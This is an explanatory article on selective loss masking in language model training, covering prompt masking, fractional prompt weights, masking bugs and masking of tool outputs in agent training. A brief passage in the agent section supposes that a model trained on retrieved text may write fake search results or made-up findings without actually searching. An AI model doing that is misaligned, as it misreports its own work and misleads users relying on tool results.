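# Selective loss masking: how the choice of trained tokens shapes a language model's behavior

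## What a loss mask does and what it leaves in place

A large language model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every possible next token. Tokens are words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands or more. Developers train the model on existing text by comparing its probabilities at each position with the token that came next. In selective loss masking, they ignore how well the model predicts tokens they have chosen, but the model still reads those tokens as part of the text. The most familiar use is in chat models, where developers usually count only the model's predictions of the assistant's replies, not of the user's messages. Researchers have also masked toxic passages, private details and hazardous material, hoping that a model could read such text without learning to produce it.

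### Next-token training

Cross-entropy loss measures how badly a model predicted a token. It equals −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual token. The loss is 0 when p = 1, about 1 when p = 0.37, and about 3 when p = 0.05. Training software averages the losses over many tokens and computes the gradient of that average, which is how much the average would change if each of the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) rose slightly on its own. A gradient step then moves every parameter a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss. For one prediction, the step pushes the correct token's score up in proportion to 1 − p and every other token's score down in proportion to that token's own probability. The corrections are therefore largest for bad predictions and shrink almost to zero as p approaches 1.

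Developers train language models in stages. Pretraining uses a very large and broad body of text. The pretrained models used in *How Far Can Camels Go?* (Wang, Ivison and colleagues, 2023), for example, were trained on between 180 billion and 2 trillion tokens. Midtraining continues on a smaller, targeted corpus, and fine-tuning uses examples of the wanted behavior, such as requests paired with good answers. Developers can apply a loss mask at any of these stages.

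### The masked objective

Write xᵢ for the i-th token of a text and mᵢ for its loss mask, which is 1 if the prediction of that token counts and 0 if it does not. The masked loss is

L = Σᵢ mᵢ · [−log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)] / Σᵢ mᵢ

The formula averages the loss over the unmasked tokens. Each prediction is conditioned on every earlier token, x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, including the masked ones. Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024) used this formula to limit memorization in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!*. Wang and colleagues masked the user's side of chat data in the same way but wrote the loss as a sum rather than an average.

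Suppose a user writes "Name Peru's capital" and the assistant replies "It is Lima". In this example, each word is one token, and a start marker comes first so that "Name" has something before it.

| Token | Name | Peru's | capital | It | is | Lima |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Loss mask | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Without a mask, the average loss is 7.0 / 6, or 1.17. The user's three words account for 6.0 of that total, so training mostly adjusts the parameters to predict what a user would ask. With the mask, the average is 1.0 / 3, or 0.33, and the word "It" accounts for half of the remaining loss. The model is the same in both calculations, so the lower average doesn't mean the model is better, and losses computed under different masks are not comparable.

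The denominator affects how much weight each kept token gets. Each of the three reply tokens had a weight of 1/6 before masking and has a weight of 1/3 after it. If the developer had divided by all six tokens, the loss would have been 0.17 and the weights would have stayed at 1/6. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, compares the two denominators for masks that keep 20% of the response. Dividing by the number of kept tokens makes each one's update about five times larger than dividing by the total number. Part of a result attributed to a mask's choice of tokens may therefore come from larger updates.

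In code, the mask is usually a special label. *CrossEntropyLoss*, a loss function in the neural network library PyTorch, skips every target labeled −100 and by default averages the loss over the rest. If the mask covers every token, the average becomes zero divided by zero, and TorchLean's *NN.Examples.BugZoo.IgnoredLabelLoss* records a bug report in which PyTorch returned "nan" (not a number) for such a mask. Hugging Face, the company behind the Transformers library, documents that targets are shifted by one place, so the prediction at position i has the token at position i + 1 as its target, and the first token of a sequence is never a target.

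A subtler error arises when software splits the data for one gradient step into several batches. Suppose one batch has 10 counted tokens and another has 1,000. Averaging the two batch averages gives each token in the small batch a hundred times the weight of a token in the large one. Hugging Face made this error in its training code, and its *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024) describes the fix, which divides the total loss of all the batches by their total number of counted tokens.

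Developers sometimes want to weight tokens unequally. The fine-tuning of Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) first averages the loss over all output tokens, then switches to averaging within each conversation before averaging across conversations, so that long outputs dominate less. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an example with two responses, one of five tokens with a mean loss of 2.8 and one of ten tokens with a mean loss of 1.9. The batch loss is 2.35 if each response counts equally and 2.2 if each token does.

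### Two roles for every token

In the example, the word "Peru's" is used in two ways during training. The model predicts it after "Name", then uses it to predict everything that follows, especially "Lima". *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls these the token's target role and its context role. *AlphaToken* (Liu, Wu and Du, 2026) makes the same distinction between a token as a label and a token as context.

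Yuan and colleagues make the distinction precise by writing the training text as two streams, a target stream y and a context stream c. The loss at each position is −log p(yᵢ | c₁, …, cᵢ₋₁). Ordinary training puts the same text in both streams. A loss mask removes a token from the target stream but leaves it in the context stream. A token's own loss measures only how well the model predicts it, while its effect as context appears in the losses of later tokens. When they corrupted one stream at a time, they found that the same bad token has different effects as a target and as context.

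### How gradient reaches a masked token

A loss mask removes the gradient from the model's predictions of the masked tokens, but gradient still flows through its processing of them, because a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, passes information from earlier tokens to later ones. Practical guides often omit this distinction and state that masked tokens get no gradient. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), for instance, lists prompt tokens under "NO gradient".

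At each position, a transformer computes a hidden state, a list of numbers that it revises layer by layer. Attention carries information from earlier positions to later ones. The model computes a key and a value from each position's hidden state, then compares a later position's query with the earlier keys to get weights that sum to 1. The output of attention is the weighted sum of the values. Because of the shift by one, the model predicts "Lima" at the position of "is". Suppose this position gives "Peru's" a weight of 0.4.

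Training then runs the computation backward. The loss on "Lima" determines how the output at "is", and therefore the attention output there, should have been different. That attention output contains 0.4 times the value from "Peru's", so this value receives 0.4 times the correction. The correction then passes to the parameters that computed the value and to the earlier layers that built the hidden state at "Peru's". If other positions also attend to "Peru's", their corrections add up. The general rule, which appears in a proof in *Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse* (2026), is that the gradient on the values equals the transposed matrix of attention weights times the gradient on the attention outputs. A second path runs through the keys and changes how much attention "Peru's" receives. Liu and colleagues show that this path's contribution is smaller under certain conditions, so they leave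 it out of their approximation.

Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, split the gradient at every position into these two sources. With the loss mask written in, and leaving out the common denominator, their decomposition reads

gradient at position i = mᵢ₊₁ · (gradient from predicting xᵢ₊₁) + Σⱼ﹥ᵢ mⱼ₊₁ · (gradient sent back to i from predicting xⱼ₊₁)

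Masking the next token sets the first term to zero, but the second term remains as long as some later token counts toward the loss. All the training signal for "Name" and "Peru's" therefore comes through attention. At "capital", the model predicts the unmasked "It", so that position receives the correction directly. A masked stretch contributes nothing to the update only when no counted token follows it.

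How much this path matters depends on the setting. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) removed it by training models in which no loss could send gradient to earlier positions. On an artificial task that rewards preparing a calculation in advance, the error rose from 0.003 to 1.03 in one configuration, close to the 1.26 of a model that always answers zero. On ordinary text, removing the path hurt small GPT-2-type models only slightly, but the harm grew with scale and became noticeable at 2.8 billion parameters. The small effect on the GPT-2-type models is weak evidence that models learn little at masked positions. Those models still had a loss at every position, and features that help predict the next word tend to help with later words too. Most positions in a masked stretch have no such loss to build those features.

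Tokens that are never targets can also change how training affects the rest of the model. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Pause Token Fine-Tuning Dynamics*, trained a small transformer on one family of number sequences and then on another, with or without a loss-masked "pause" token after each number. Both versions learned the second family equally well. Afterward, the loss on the first family was near 6 without pauses and near 1.5 with them, so the pauses had preserved much of the earlier learning. In a separate test on arithmetic reasoning, pauses increased the information held in the token just before them. Most of that effect remained when the model also had to predict the pauses, so the mask was not its main cause.

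There is evidence that fine-tuning often works by changing how a model processes its prompt. In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) copied the stored keys and values of prompt tokens from a fine-tuned model into the original model, which then wrote the answer with its own unchanged parameters. Habits such as always replying in German mostly transferred, but skills such as extracting records into a fixed format did not. The experiment did not vary the loss mask, and the fine-tuned models seemed to depend less on the prompt at higher learning rates. Still, the result fits the gradient calculation: much of the new behavior can come from how the model processes text that a developer thinks of as mere input.

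### Attention masks, removal and BERT-style masking

The word "mask" has several meanings. An attention mask sets some attention weights to zero, so that one position cannot draw on another. Every model of the kind described here has one that hides later tokens from earlier positions, since otherwise the model could use the token it is meant to predict. Monea and colleagues used both an attention mask and a loss mask when they packed unrelated documents into one long sequence, separated by end-of-text markers. The attention mask kept positions in one document from drawing on the others. The loss mask dropped the prediction made at each marker, because nothing in one document helps to predict how the next begins. The first word of a document was therefore not a target, though later positions in that document could still draw on it.

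Removal replaces a token with a placeholder, so the model neither predicts nor reads it. Unlike a loss mask, removal also changes the context for every later prediction. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of this change by fine-tuning models on examples whose responses contained a secret code. No input tokens counted in the loss, and the input either showed the code or had it blacked out. Models that could see the code learned to copy it, and failed to recall it when it was missing from the input, even after many repetitions. When the input hid the code, the models had to produce it from the surrounding details, and later recall could become reliable. The code in the input therefore affected what the models memorized from the response, even though it had no loss of its own. A developer who redacts a secret in one place but leaves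 it as a target in another can make memorization worse.

Masked language modeling, the training method of Google's 2018 model BERT, is close to the reverse of a loss mask. It replaces some input tokens with a placeholder and trains the model to predict them, so the loss falls on the hidden tokens. Some recent diffusion language models, which generate text by filling in placeholders, train in a similar way. For example, the loss in *LLaDA2.0-Uni* (2026) counts only the hidden positions. According to *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026), earlier work on such models hid tokens only in the response during fine-tuning, which leaves the prompt visible but excluded from the loss, as in prompt masking for chat models. The paper's own method hides tokens anywhere in the prompt or response, so the model learns to predict prompt tokens too.

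### The choices at a single token

A loss mask is a special case of weighting each token's loss. If the mask value mᵢ is replaced with a weight wᵢ that can take any value, training can encourage or discourage a token to different degrees. Removing tokens or adding markers also changes what the model reads.

| Choice | Weight on predicting the token | What later predictions read |
|---|---|---|
| Full loss | 1 | the token |
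| Reduced weight | between 0 and 1 | the token |
| Zero loss (loss mask) | 0 | the token |
| Reversed loss | below 0, or a separate penalty | the token |
| Removal | none | a placeholder |
| Marker beside the token | usually 1 | the token and a sign of its kind |

Zero is special on this scale because it does not directly push a token's probability up or down, whereas a reversed loss pushes it down. In preference training of the kind that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes, the update raises the probabilities of tokens in the preferred response and lowers those of tokens in the rejected one. Simply flipping the sign of the loss makes it fall without limit as the token's probability approaches zero. Unlikelihood loss penalizes a bad token without this problem. A marker leaves the token's probability alone and changes the contexts in which the model learns to use the token. Yuan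 and colleagues, for example, kept the full loss on unreliable tokens and added a learned signal to the input so that every later prediction could take the unreliability into account.

Each of these choices determines which tokens the model learns to produce, which it learns to use as context, and what remains untrained. In the six-word exchange, the model learns to produce "It is Lima" and to use "Peru's" when doing so. Because the question is masked, training does not directly adjust how likely the model is to write "Name Peru's capital" itself.

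A model can still produce tokens that were masked in training, and training can still change how likely it is to produce them. All positions share the same parameters, so a step that improves the prediction of a trained token such as "Lima" also shifts predictions everywhere else, including at the masked words. Hans and colleagues note that when a model generating text reaches a token that the mask excluded, it has to make an unsupervised "guess". In pretraining, that guess depends on similar text that was included in the loss. In fine-tuning, it depends mostly on what the model learned before the mask was applied, so a model that could already write the masked material will often still be able to.

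## Masking the prompt in instruction tuning

Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on requests paired with good answers, and most developers who do it mask the requests. Wang and colleagues convert every dataset to one chat format, in which a user marker opens each request, an assistant marker opens each reply, and an end marker closes the reply. They compute the loss only on tokens between an assistant marker and the next user marker, so mᵢ in the masked-loss formula is 1 for those tokens and 0 for all others.

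Suppose the user who asked for Peru's capital goes on to ask about Chile's. With the markers written out, the chat has fifteen tokens.

| First exchange | user marker | Name | Peru's | capital | assistant marker | It | is | Lima | end marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss mask | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

| Second exchange | user marker | And | Chile's | assistant marker | Santiago | end marker |
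|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss mask | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Six tokens count toward the loss. The model predicts "It" at the position of the assistant marker, so it learns how to begin an answer even though the marker itself is never a target. "Lima" is a target in the first exchange and part of the context for predicting "Santiago" in the second. The end markers are also targets, so the model learns to end its answers with one, and the chat software ends the turn when it does. Nothing directly trains the model to write the second user marker or the question after it.

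Developers differ on how many of the assistant's replies in a conversation to include in the loss. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes one model with two versions, the first of which answers directly and was trained with loss on every assistant turn. The second reasons before answering and was trained with loss only on the final turn, including its reasoning, so its developers split each conversation into up to five training examples, each ending at a different reply.

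### The usual reasons, and which of them have evidence

The basic argument for masking the prompt is that a chat model should answer requests and doesn't need to write them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* adds that loss on the prompt wastes gradient signal and can make the model memorize prompts. *Pearl-Chat* (2026), a report on a Luganda-language chat model, says masking is meant to save capacity that would otherwise go to predicting what users ask. Neither source tests these claims.

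*Sam Marks's Shortform* calls training on whole chat transcripts "by far, the most common mistake" in empirical alignment research. One reply describes a customer-service model from 2021 that made an extremely inappropriate sexual comment during a demonstration for a potential customer. Its developer eventually found that a user had once said the same thing to the model. The replies also include doubts about whether training on both sides of a chat usually does harm, since models often improve when they train on related side tasks.

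A speech model gives clearer evidence of copying. *BanglaBox* (2026) describes a Bangla text-to-speech system that takes a recording of a voice as its prompt and speaks new text in that voice. By step 1,500 of training without the prompt mask, the model was repeating the first 1.5 to 2 seconds of the recording before it spoke the text. Its voice-similarity rating fell from 4.51 to 3.92. The version trained with the mask never had this problem. The effect may well be milder in a text chat, where role markers separate the prompt from the reply.

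For text chat, the measured benefit is modest. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) reports that masking user turns raised the scores of SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, by a few points on most benchmarks. The gain was largest on IFEval, which checks whether answers obey explicit instructions such as a word limit. Hugging Face suspects that a model trained this way is less likely to restate the prompt.

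### When loss on the prompt helps

In *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained on the instructions as well as the answers, leaving out only the fixed markers of the chat format. In their main experiments, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a base model (pretrained only), on seven datasets, with and without masking the instructions. They tested the resulting models on 18 standard language tasks and three open-ended benchmarks. One of the benchmarks, AlpacaEval 1.0, measures how often GPT-4 prefers the model's answer to that of an older OpenAI model.

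| Training data | Examples | 18-task mean, masked | 18-task mean, unmasked | AlpacaEval 1.0, masked | AlpacaEval 1.0, unmasked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMA | 1,030 | 48.79 | 49.60 | 33.06 | 32.94 |
| Alpagasus Dolly 3k | 2,996 | 46.58 | 48.95 | 13.42 | 15.11 |
| Alpagasus Dolly 9k | 9,229 | 45.54 | 48.00 | 21.54 | 30.77 |
| Less MMLU Chat | 13,533 | 47.18 | 47.84 | 4.42 | 9.78 |
| Less Tydiqa | 13,533 | 48.21 | 48.70 | 5.12 | 10.10 |

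The 18-task mean was higher without prompt masking on all seven datasets. But Llama-2-7B scored 49.32 before any fine-tuning, and on every dataset except LIMA the unmasked model scored below that, though by less than the masked model did. The AlpacaEval scores that doubled also started very low, compared with 79.04 for Meta's own chat version of the model.

The gain was larger when instructions were long and answers short. It was larger for the Science Literature dataset, whose instructions are on average 24.7 times as long as its answers, than for Tulu V2, whose instructions are half as long as its answers. The gain also grew as Shi and colleagues cut the number of training examples while keeping the ratio of instruction length to answer length near 10.

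They attribute both patterns to overfitting. A model that trains only on a few short answers can quickly memorize them, and predicting the instructions gives it something else to learn. The losses fit this account. When loss was measured only on the answers, the unmasked LIMA model had a higher loss than the masked one on its training data (1.45 against 1.37) and a lower loss on new data (1.17 against 1.32). Its answers to training prompts also overlapped less with the training answers.

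A more direct way to limit overfitting is to penalize the model when its predictions move away from the base model's. When Shi and colleagues added such a penalty to masked training on Alpagasus Dolly 9k, the 18-task mean stayed at 49.31, but the score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a harder version of the benchmark, fell from 2.28 to 0.04. The penalty preserved the old abilities by preventing the model from learning to follow instructions. Even so, they do not propose dropping the mask in general.

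### Fractional prompt weights

A developer can also give prompt tokens a weight between 0 and 1. OpenAI's fine-tuning service offered this setting until January 2024, with a default of 0.01. According to its documentation, the setting could stabilize training on short answers. Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024) tested this claim in *Instruction Fine-Tuning*. They trained two Llama models on three datasets with ten prompt weights, in 60 runs, and scored each run on 13 benchmarks. The datasets had answer-to-prompt length ratios of 7.83, 3.27 and 0.08.

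The prompt weight had a statistically significant effect only on the short-answer dataset, where the ratio was 0.08. There, the fitted curve for the combined score was

score = −4.284 · (w − 0.652)² + 0.781, with w = (prompt weight)^0.301

The curve peaks at w = 0.652, which corresponds to a prompt weight of about 0.24. That figure averages over very different tasks. Scores on four multiple-choice and short-answer benchmarks were highest with prompt weights between 0.01 and 0.1, though changing the weight moved them by less than two percentage points. Scores on the two benchmarks that require long answers were highest with weights near 1 and rose by around 20 points. On seven of the benchmarks, a full mask was almost always the worst choice for this dataset.

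Even at a weight of 0.24, the prompt can outweigh the answer when answers are short. The average short-answer example had 179 prompt tokens and 15 answer tokens, so the prompt counts as much as 43 answer tokens, about three quarters of the total weight. OpenAI's default of 0.01 would give it about 11%.

Huerta-Enochian and Ko suggest two possible reasons why a small prompt weight improved the scores. Small weights kept the model's parameters closer to their pretrained values, while weights above about 0.1 reduced memorization of the training answers. Four other common ways of limiting overfitting gave lower combined scores. Stability doesn't explain the improvement, because a small prompt weight made the training loss fluctuate more than a full mask did.

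The researchers built the short-answer dataset by taking examples with long answers, moving each answer into the prompt and asking the model to guess the original question. At a prompt weight of 1, the model therefore practiced predicting ordinary long answers, which is the skill the two long-answer benchmarks test. The 20-point gain may be weak evidence about datasets whose prompts contain only requests. The researchers also used a single random seed. In a follow-up with two non-reversed datasets, with ratios of 1.77 and 0.83, scores still tended to rise with the prompt weight, but the relationship was weaker.

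Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, varied the loss weights on both the prompt and the response. Each weight could be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1, which gives 35 settings when the case where both are 0 is excluded. They tried every setting on five models and three datasets, for 525 fine-tuned models. The usual setting, 0 for the prompt and 1 for the response, did not have the best average over five benchmarks for any of the 15 pairs of model and dataset. The best setting beat it by 6.55% on average.

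That average probably overstates what a developer would gain, because it takes the best of 35 settings on the same benchmarks that measure the improvement. If the settings were all equally good and differed only by noise, the usual one would still come out best in none of the 15 comparisons about 65% of the time. Six of the gains were above 10%, including a rise from 53.24 to 64.02 for Mistral-7B on the Alpaca-Cleaned dataset, and the other nine were below 5%. A later training stage, in which the models learned from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, provided a fairer test. When Chatterjee and colleagues kept the weights they had already chosen, the advantage after this stage was 2.44%.

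They also report that a non-zero prompt weight was best in more than half of the 75 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark, and take this as strong evidence against ignoring prompts. But the count is evidence for ignoring them, because only 5 of the 35 settings gave the prompt no weight, yet one of those 5 was best about 43% of the time. Some settings also differ only in scale, such as response weights of 0.4 and 1 with no prompt weight, so any difference between the resulting models comes from the size of the updates or from noise.

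Their analysis conflicts with the two studies from 2024 on the effect of answer length. The best prompt weight tended to be higher for datasets with longer answers relative to prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.5. But they had only three datasets, and 0.5 is the weakest positive rank correlation possible with three. The earlier finding that prompt loss helps most with short answers is based on more data.

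The results on IFEval are harder to reconcile. Chatterjee and colleagues found that the prompt weights that worked best on IFEval averaged 0.48, the highest of their five benchmarks, while Hugging Face found that masking helped most on IFEval. Hugging Face compared only masked and unmasked training, so an intermediate weight might have beaten both. The two studies also used different models and data.

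One result undercuts the claim that loss on prompts is wasted, since models evidently learned something about following requests by predicting them. Chatterjee and colleagues trained some models on prompts alone, with no loss on answers. With the large and varied Tülu-v2 dataset, these models beat their base models on every benchmark except AlpacaEval. With the two smaller datasets, they improved mainly on IFEval.

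Prompt masking is still in use despite these findings. *Pearl-Chat* and both versions of Mellum 2 use it, and *Stranger, Fan, or Peer?* (2026), a study of dialogue between characters with set biographies, uses it for all the fine-tuned models in its main experiments. There is little evidence that masking does much harm when data is plentiful and answers are long. When answers are short or there are only a thousand examples, developers have good reason to try a fractional weight on the prompt tokens and to choose that weight using data kept separate from the final test.

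### What the model learns about users

Prompt masking trains the model to produce the responses in a conversation but not the prompts. In measurements on Tülu-v2, Chatterjee and colleagues found that ordinary masked training left the probability of the responses mostly unchanged from the base model but lowered the probability of the prompts. Because the mask excluded the prompts from the loss, this drop was a side effect of training on the responses.

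*Beyond the Assistant Turn* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle, 2026) tested eleven finished chat models. Each model answered a question, software made it write the user's next message, and another model judged whether that message was a genuine follow-up. At temperature 0, where a model always picks its most likely token, genuine follow-ups were rare. The Qwen3.5 models usually repeated the original question, while OpenAI's gpt-oss models repeated the assistant's answer. With more random sampling, Qwen3.5-27B's rate of genuine follow-ups on school math problems rose from 0% to 22%, so the model could write such messages but did not favor them.

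Another experiment by Shekkizhar and colleagues suggests that the mask is not the cause of the low rate of genuine follow-ups. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B on about 5,000 multi-turn examples with loss only on the assistant's turns, so the model read users' follow-ups as context but was never trained to predict them. Genuine follow-ups rose from 1% to 48% on one benchmark and from 2% to 46% on another, while accuracy on the math problems fell from 62.9% to 40.3%. Reading the follow-ups may have taught the model something about how users continue a conversation, or the training may only have stopped it from repeating the question. Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that single-turn training data and the conventions of chat formats may explain the low rates in the original models.

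Developers can reverse the mask to get a model that writes convincingly as a user. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained base models to predict the user's messages in 343,951 real conversations, given the assistant's replies and a short summary of what the user wanted. They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token, on users' messages from a separate dataset. Their 8-billion-parameter model had a perplexity of 7.42, compared with 36.29 for Meta's instruction-tuned model of the same size.

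The training also changed how the models behaved. In one test, the user asks a multiple-choice question, the assistant says it doesn't know, and the model has to write the user's next message. GPT-4o, prompted to play the user, stayed in the role without giving an answer 39% of the time, compared with 94% for the trained user model. The trained model was also much better at ending conversations where real users had ended them. In math and coding conversations, GPT-4o as the assistant scored 74.6% when GPT-4o also played the user, but 57.4% when the trained model did. An assistant tested only against models prompted to play the user may look better than it is.

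These comparisons show that loss on user turns improves a model's ability to predict user messages, but they are weaker evidence that masking destroys that ability. In all of the comparisons by Naous and colleagues, Meta's instruction-tuned models predicted user messages better than the corresponding base models, the opposite of what the prompt probabilities in Chatterjee and colleagues' experiment would suggest. The base models may have done worse because they were trained on little chat-formatted text. They were still the better starting point for training a user model. Among the instruction-tuned models, the larger one was the worse starting point, with a final perplexity of 27.25 against 18.45 for the smaller one.

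Leaving the prompt out of the loss has a clearer drawback in diffusion language models. *Unlocking Prompt Infilling Capability for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) points out that these models could in principle fill gaps in a prompt from the response that follows it. Fine-tuning that hides only response tokens never trains them to do this.

### Masking by accident

The end marker is easy to mask by mistake. Examples in a batch differ in length, so software adds padding tokens to the shorter ones and masks the padding. Some models have no padding token, so developers often use the end marker instead. If the software then identifies padding by that token, it also masks the real end markers. In the chat about Peru and Chile, the mask on both end markers would change from 1 to 0.

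The model would still learn to write "It is Lima" but would get no direct training to stop there. A base model fine-tuned this way may keep writing, perhaps inventing a user message. A model that learned to stop in earlier chat training may still stop, which hides the error. The error can't show up in the training loss, because the loss doesn't include the missing predictions.

Masking padding by position avoids the problem. *BanglaBox* does this by excluding every position after the end of each example from the loss, whatever token is there. The reversed mask in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) explicitly includes the marker that ends each user turn in the loss, so the model learns where a turn should end.

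Chat templates cause different errors. A template is a small program that turns a list of messages into one text with role markers. TRL, a widely used fine-tuning library from Hugging Face, has a setting that restricts the loss to assistant messages, described in the *TRL documentation*. According to a Hugging Face forum thread, *SFTTrainerflags blocks assistant_only_loss=True*, the setting works only if the data is in the expected conversational format and the template marks where the assistant's text begins and ends. The library rejects the setting for models that can also process images, even when the training data is all text.

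*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* shows another way to mask the prompt, which is to search for the assistant's header and compute the loss only on what follows. If the header in the code doesn't match the one in the data, the search finds no reply to train on. In a conversation with several turns, the software must also find where each reply ends, or it may train on later user messages. Software that can't mask an example correctly should report an error rather than continue silently.

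Even a working template can mark more tokens for training than a developer expects. In an example from Hugging Face, the mask is 0 for the 18 tokens of the user's message and 1 for the 28 tokens after it. Those 28 include the assistant's header, which Wang and colleagues leave out, and a whitespace token from the template's indentation. Training on these extra tokens is probably harmless, but they are visible only because Hugging Face printed the mask beside the tokens.

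Automatic checks catch some of these mistakes. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, advises developers to build the mask segment by segment as they assemble the text, and to do the same for tool outputs in agent training. Its code then checks that the mask is as long as the text, contains only 0s and 1s, and is not all 0s. A mask that omits every end marker or includes every user message would still pass, so someone also has to check a few examples by reading the tokens that count toward the loss.

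Benchmarks can miss errors in the context as well. While developing SmolLM3, Hugging Face found that the model did not follow instructions to play a character such as a pirate. A bug had replaced the custom system message in every training example with a default one. The answers written in character remained as targets without the instructions that explained them, and the model tended to switch character at random mid-conversation. The team noticed the problem only by chatting with the model, and fixing the bug did not change the benchmark scores.

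## Masking tool outputs and mistakes in agent training

An agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a search engine or a command line. Developers fine-tune agents on trajectories, which record an agent's reasoning, its tool calls and the outputs it received. As an extension of prompt masking, the loss usually includes everything the agent wrote but excludes the task and the tool outputs. Some developers also mask the steps where the agent made a mistake, and a few now train on the tool outputs too.

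Suppose a user asks how many of a shop's orders were above $100. The agent guesses the wrong file name, gets an error, finds the right name and finishes the task.

| Source | Text | Standard mask | Mistakes masked too | Tool outputs unmasked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | asks for the number of orders above $100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent | opens order.csv | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Tool | "file not found" | 0 | 0 | 1 |
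| Agent | lists the files | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tool | "orders.csv" | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Agent | counts the rows above $100 in orders.csv | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tool | "42" | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Agent | answers that there were 42 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each row stands for many tokens, and an agent usually writes reasoning before each tool call. The model's input is the same under all three masks and includes the wrong file name and the error message.

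### Search results in reinforcement learning

When an agent is running, software supplies the tool outputs, so the model never needs to write them. In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained models to put each search query between two markers. The software stops the model at the closing marker, runs the search, pastes three passages into the text and lets the model continue.

A model trained to predict such passages may learn to invent them. In the example, it might write the command that counts the rows, add "42" itself and answer without running it. *Can Compact Language Models Search Like Agents?* (2025) masks retrieved text for a similar reason, arguing that loss on this text encourages the model to generate external content instead of learning when and how to search. Software that always stops the model after a tool call prevents the simplest kind of invention, but the model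 could still write a fake block of search results without searching, or state made-up findings in its reasoning.

Jin and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts at each question and a reward determines the update. The reward was 1 if the final answer exactly matched the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Leaving out a rule that limits the size of each update, training increases

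J = Σₜ Iₜ · ρₜ · Aₜ / Σₜ Iₜ

Here Iₜ is the loss mask, which is 1 for tokens the model wrote and 0 for retrieved tokens. Aₜ, the advantage, estimates how much better the attempt went than expected. ρₜ is the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the version of the model that generated the attempt. Jin and colleagues apply the same mask to a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point.

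The experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, a base model. Averaged over seven question-answering datasets, the share of exactly correct answers was 0.431 with the mask and 0.343 without it. The mask improved the score on every dataset, by 0.061 to 0.128. Including the search results in the loss therefore made training less effective, but the resulting model still beat the best comparison method, which retrieved passages for an untrained model and scored 0.304.

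The benefit was smaller in *ZeroSearch* (2025), which trains agents with a simulated search engine. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the average score on the same seven datasets was 36.07 with the mask and 34.53 without it, and two of the seven scores did not change. Both studies found that training was less stable without the mask.

Jin and colleagues attribute the damage to "unintended learning dynamics" without specifying them, but the formula suggests a possible explanation. Unlike ordinary next-token training, reinforcement learning with loss on a retrieved passage makes the passage more likely when an attempt goes better than expected and less likely when it goes worse. The model did not write the passage, so the reward is a poor guide to whether it should learn to predict it. Unfamiliar text also tends to produce large gradients.

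That can't be the full explanation, however. In *SSRL* (2025), the model answers its own search queries from memory, so it writes the "retrieved" text itself, yet masking this text still improved performance. Perhaps whether the final answer is right is a poor guide to the value of each sentence in a long passage, whoever wrote it.

This evidence doesn't directly confirm the worry about invented search results. *Search-R1* and *ZeroSearch* measure final answers and training rewards, and a model can lose accuracy for many other reasons.

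### Evidence scattered over many turns

The standard mask may also have a drawback. An agent that has read ten web pages might need to combine a fact from the second page with one from the ninth. Su, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue in *ACC* that ordinary agent fine-tuning gives little training in this, a gap they call a "supervision blind spot".

Su and colleagues start their argument by splitting the loss by turn. In a trajectory with k turns, the first k − 1 terms train the model to choose its next tool call, and only the last trains it to answer the question. A masked tool output most strongly influences the prediction of the very next action, so the model mainly learns to extract whatever helps with that action. They say that the signal from the final answer becomes much weaker as it passes back through the turns in between.

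The last step of the argument is doubtful for a transformer, because attention lets the final answer's gradient reach any earlier tool output directly, without passing through each turn. A different version seems more plausible. The final answer is often short compared with everything before it, and the agent's reasoning may already contain the relevant facts by the time it writes the answer. The model can then learn to copy the answer from that reasoning, which teaches it little about finding facts in the original pages.

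Su and colleagues address this by turning each trajectory into a single long question. They collect the evidence the agent saw, shuffle it, put it after the original question and train the model to answer without tools. In one example, the agent had to find a song by the French group Indochine that a metal band covered and that appears on two live albums. It needed three searches to identify "Les Tzars". The compiled version gives the model the three useful pages in random order, mixed with irrelevant search results such as a page about treating eating disorders, which came up because the metal band is called Anorexia Nervosa.

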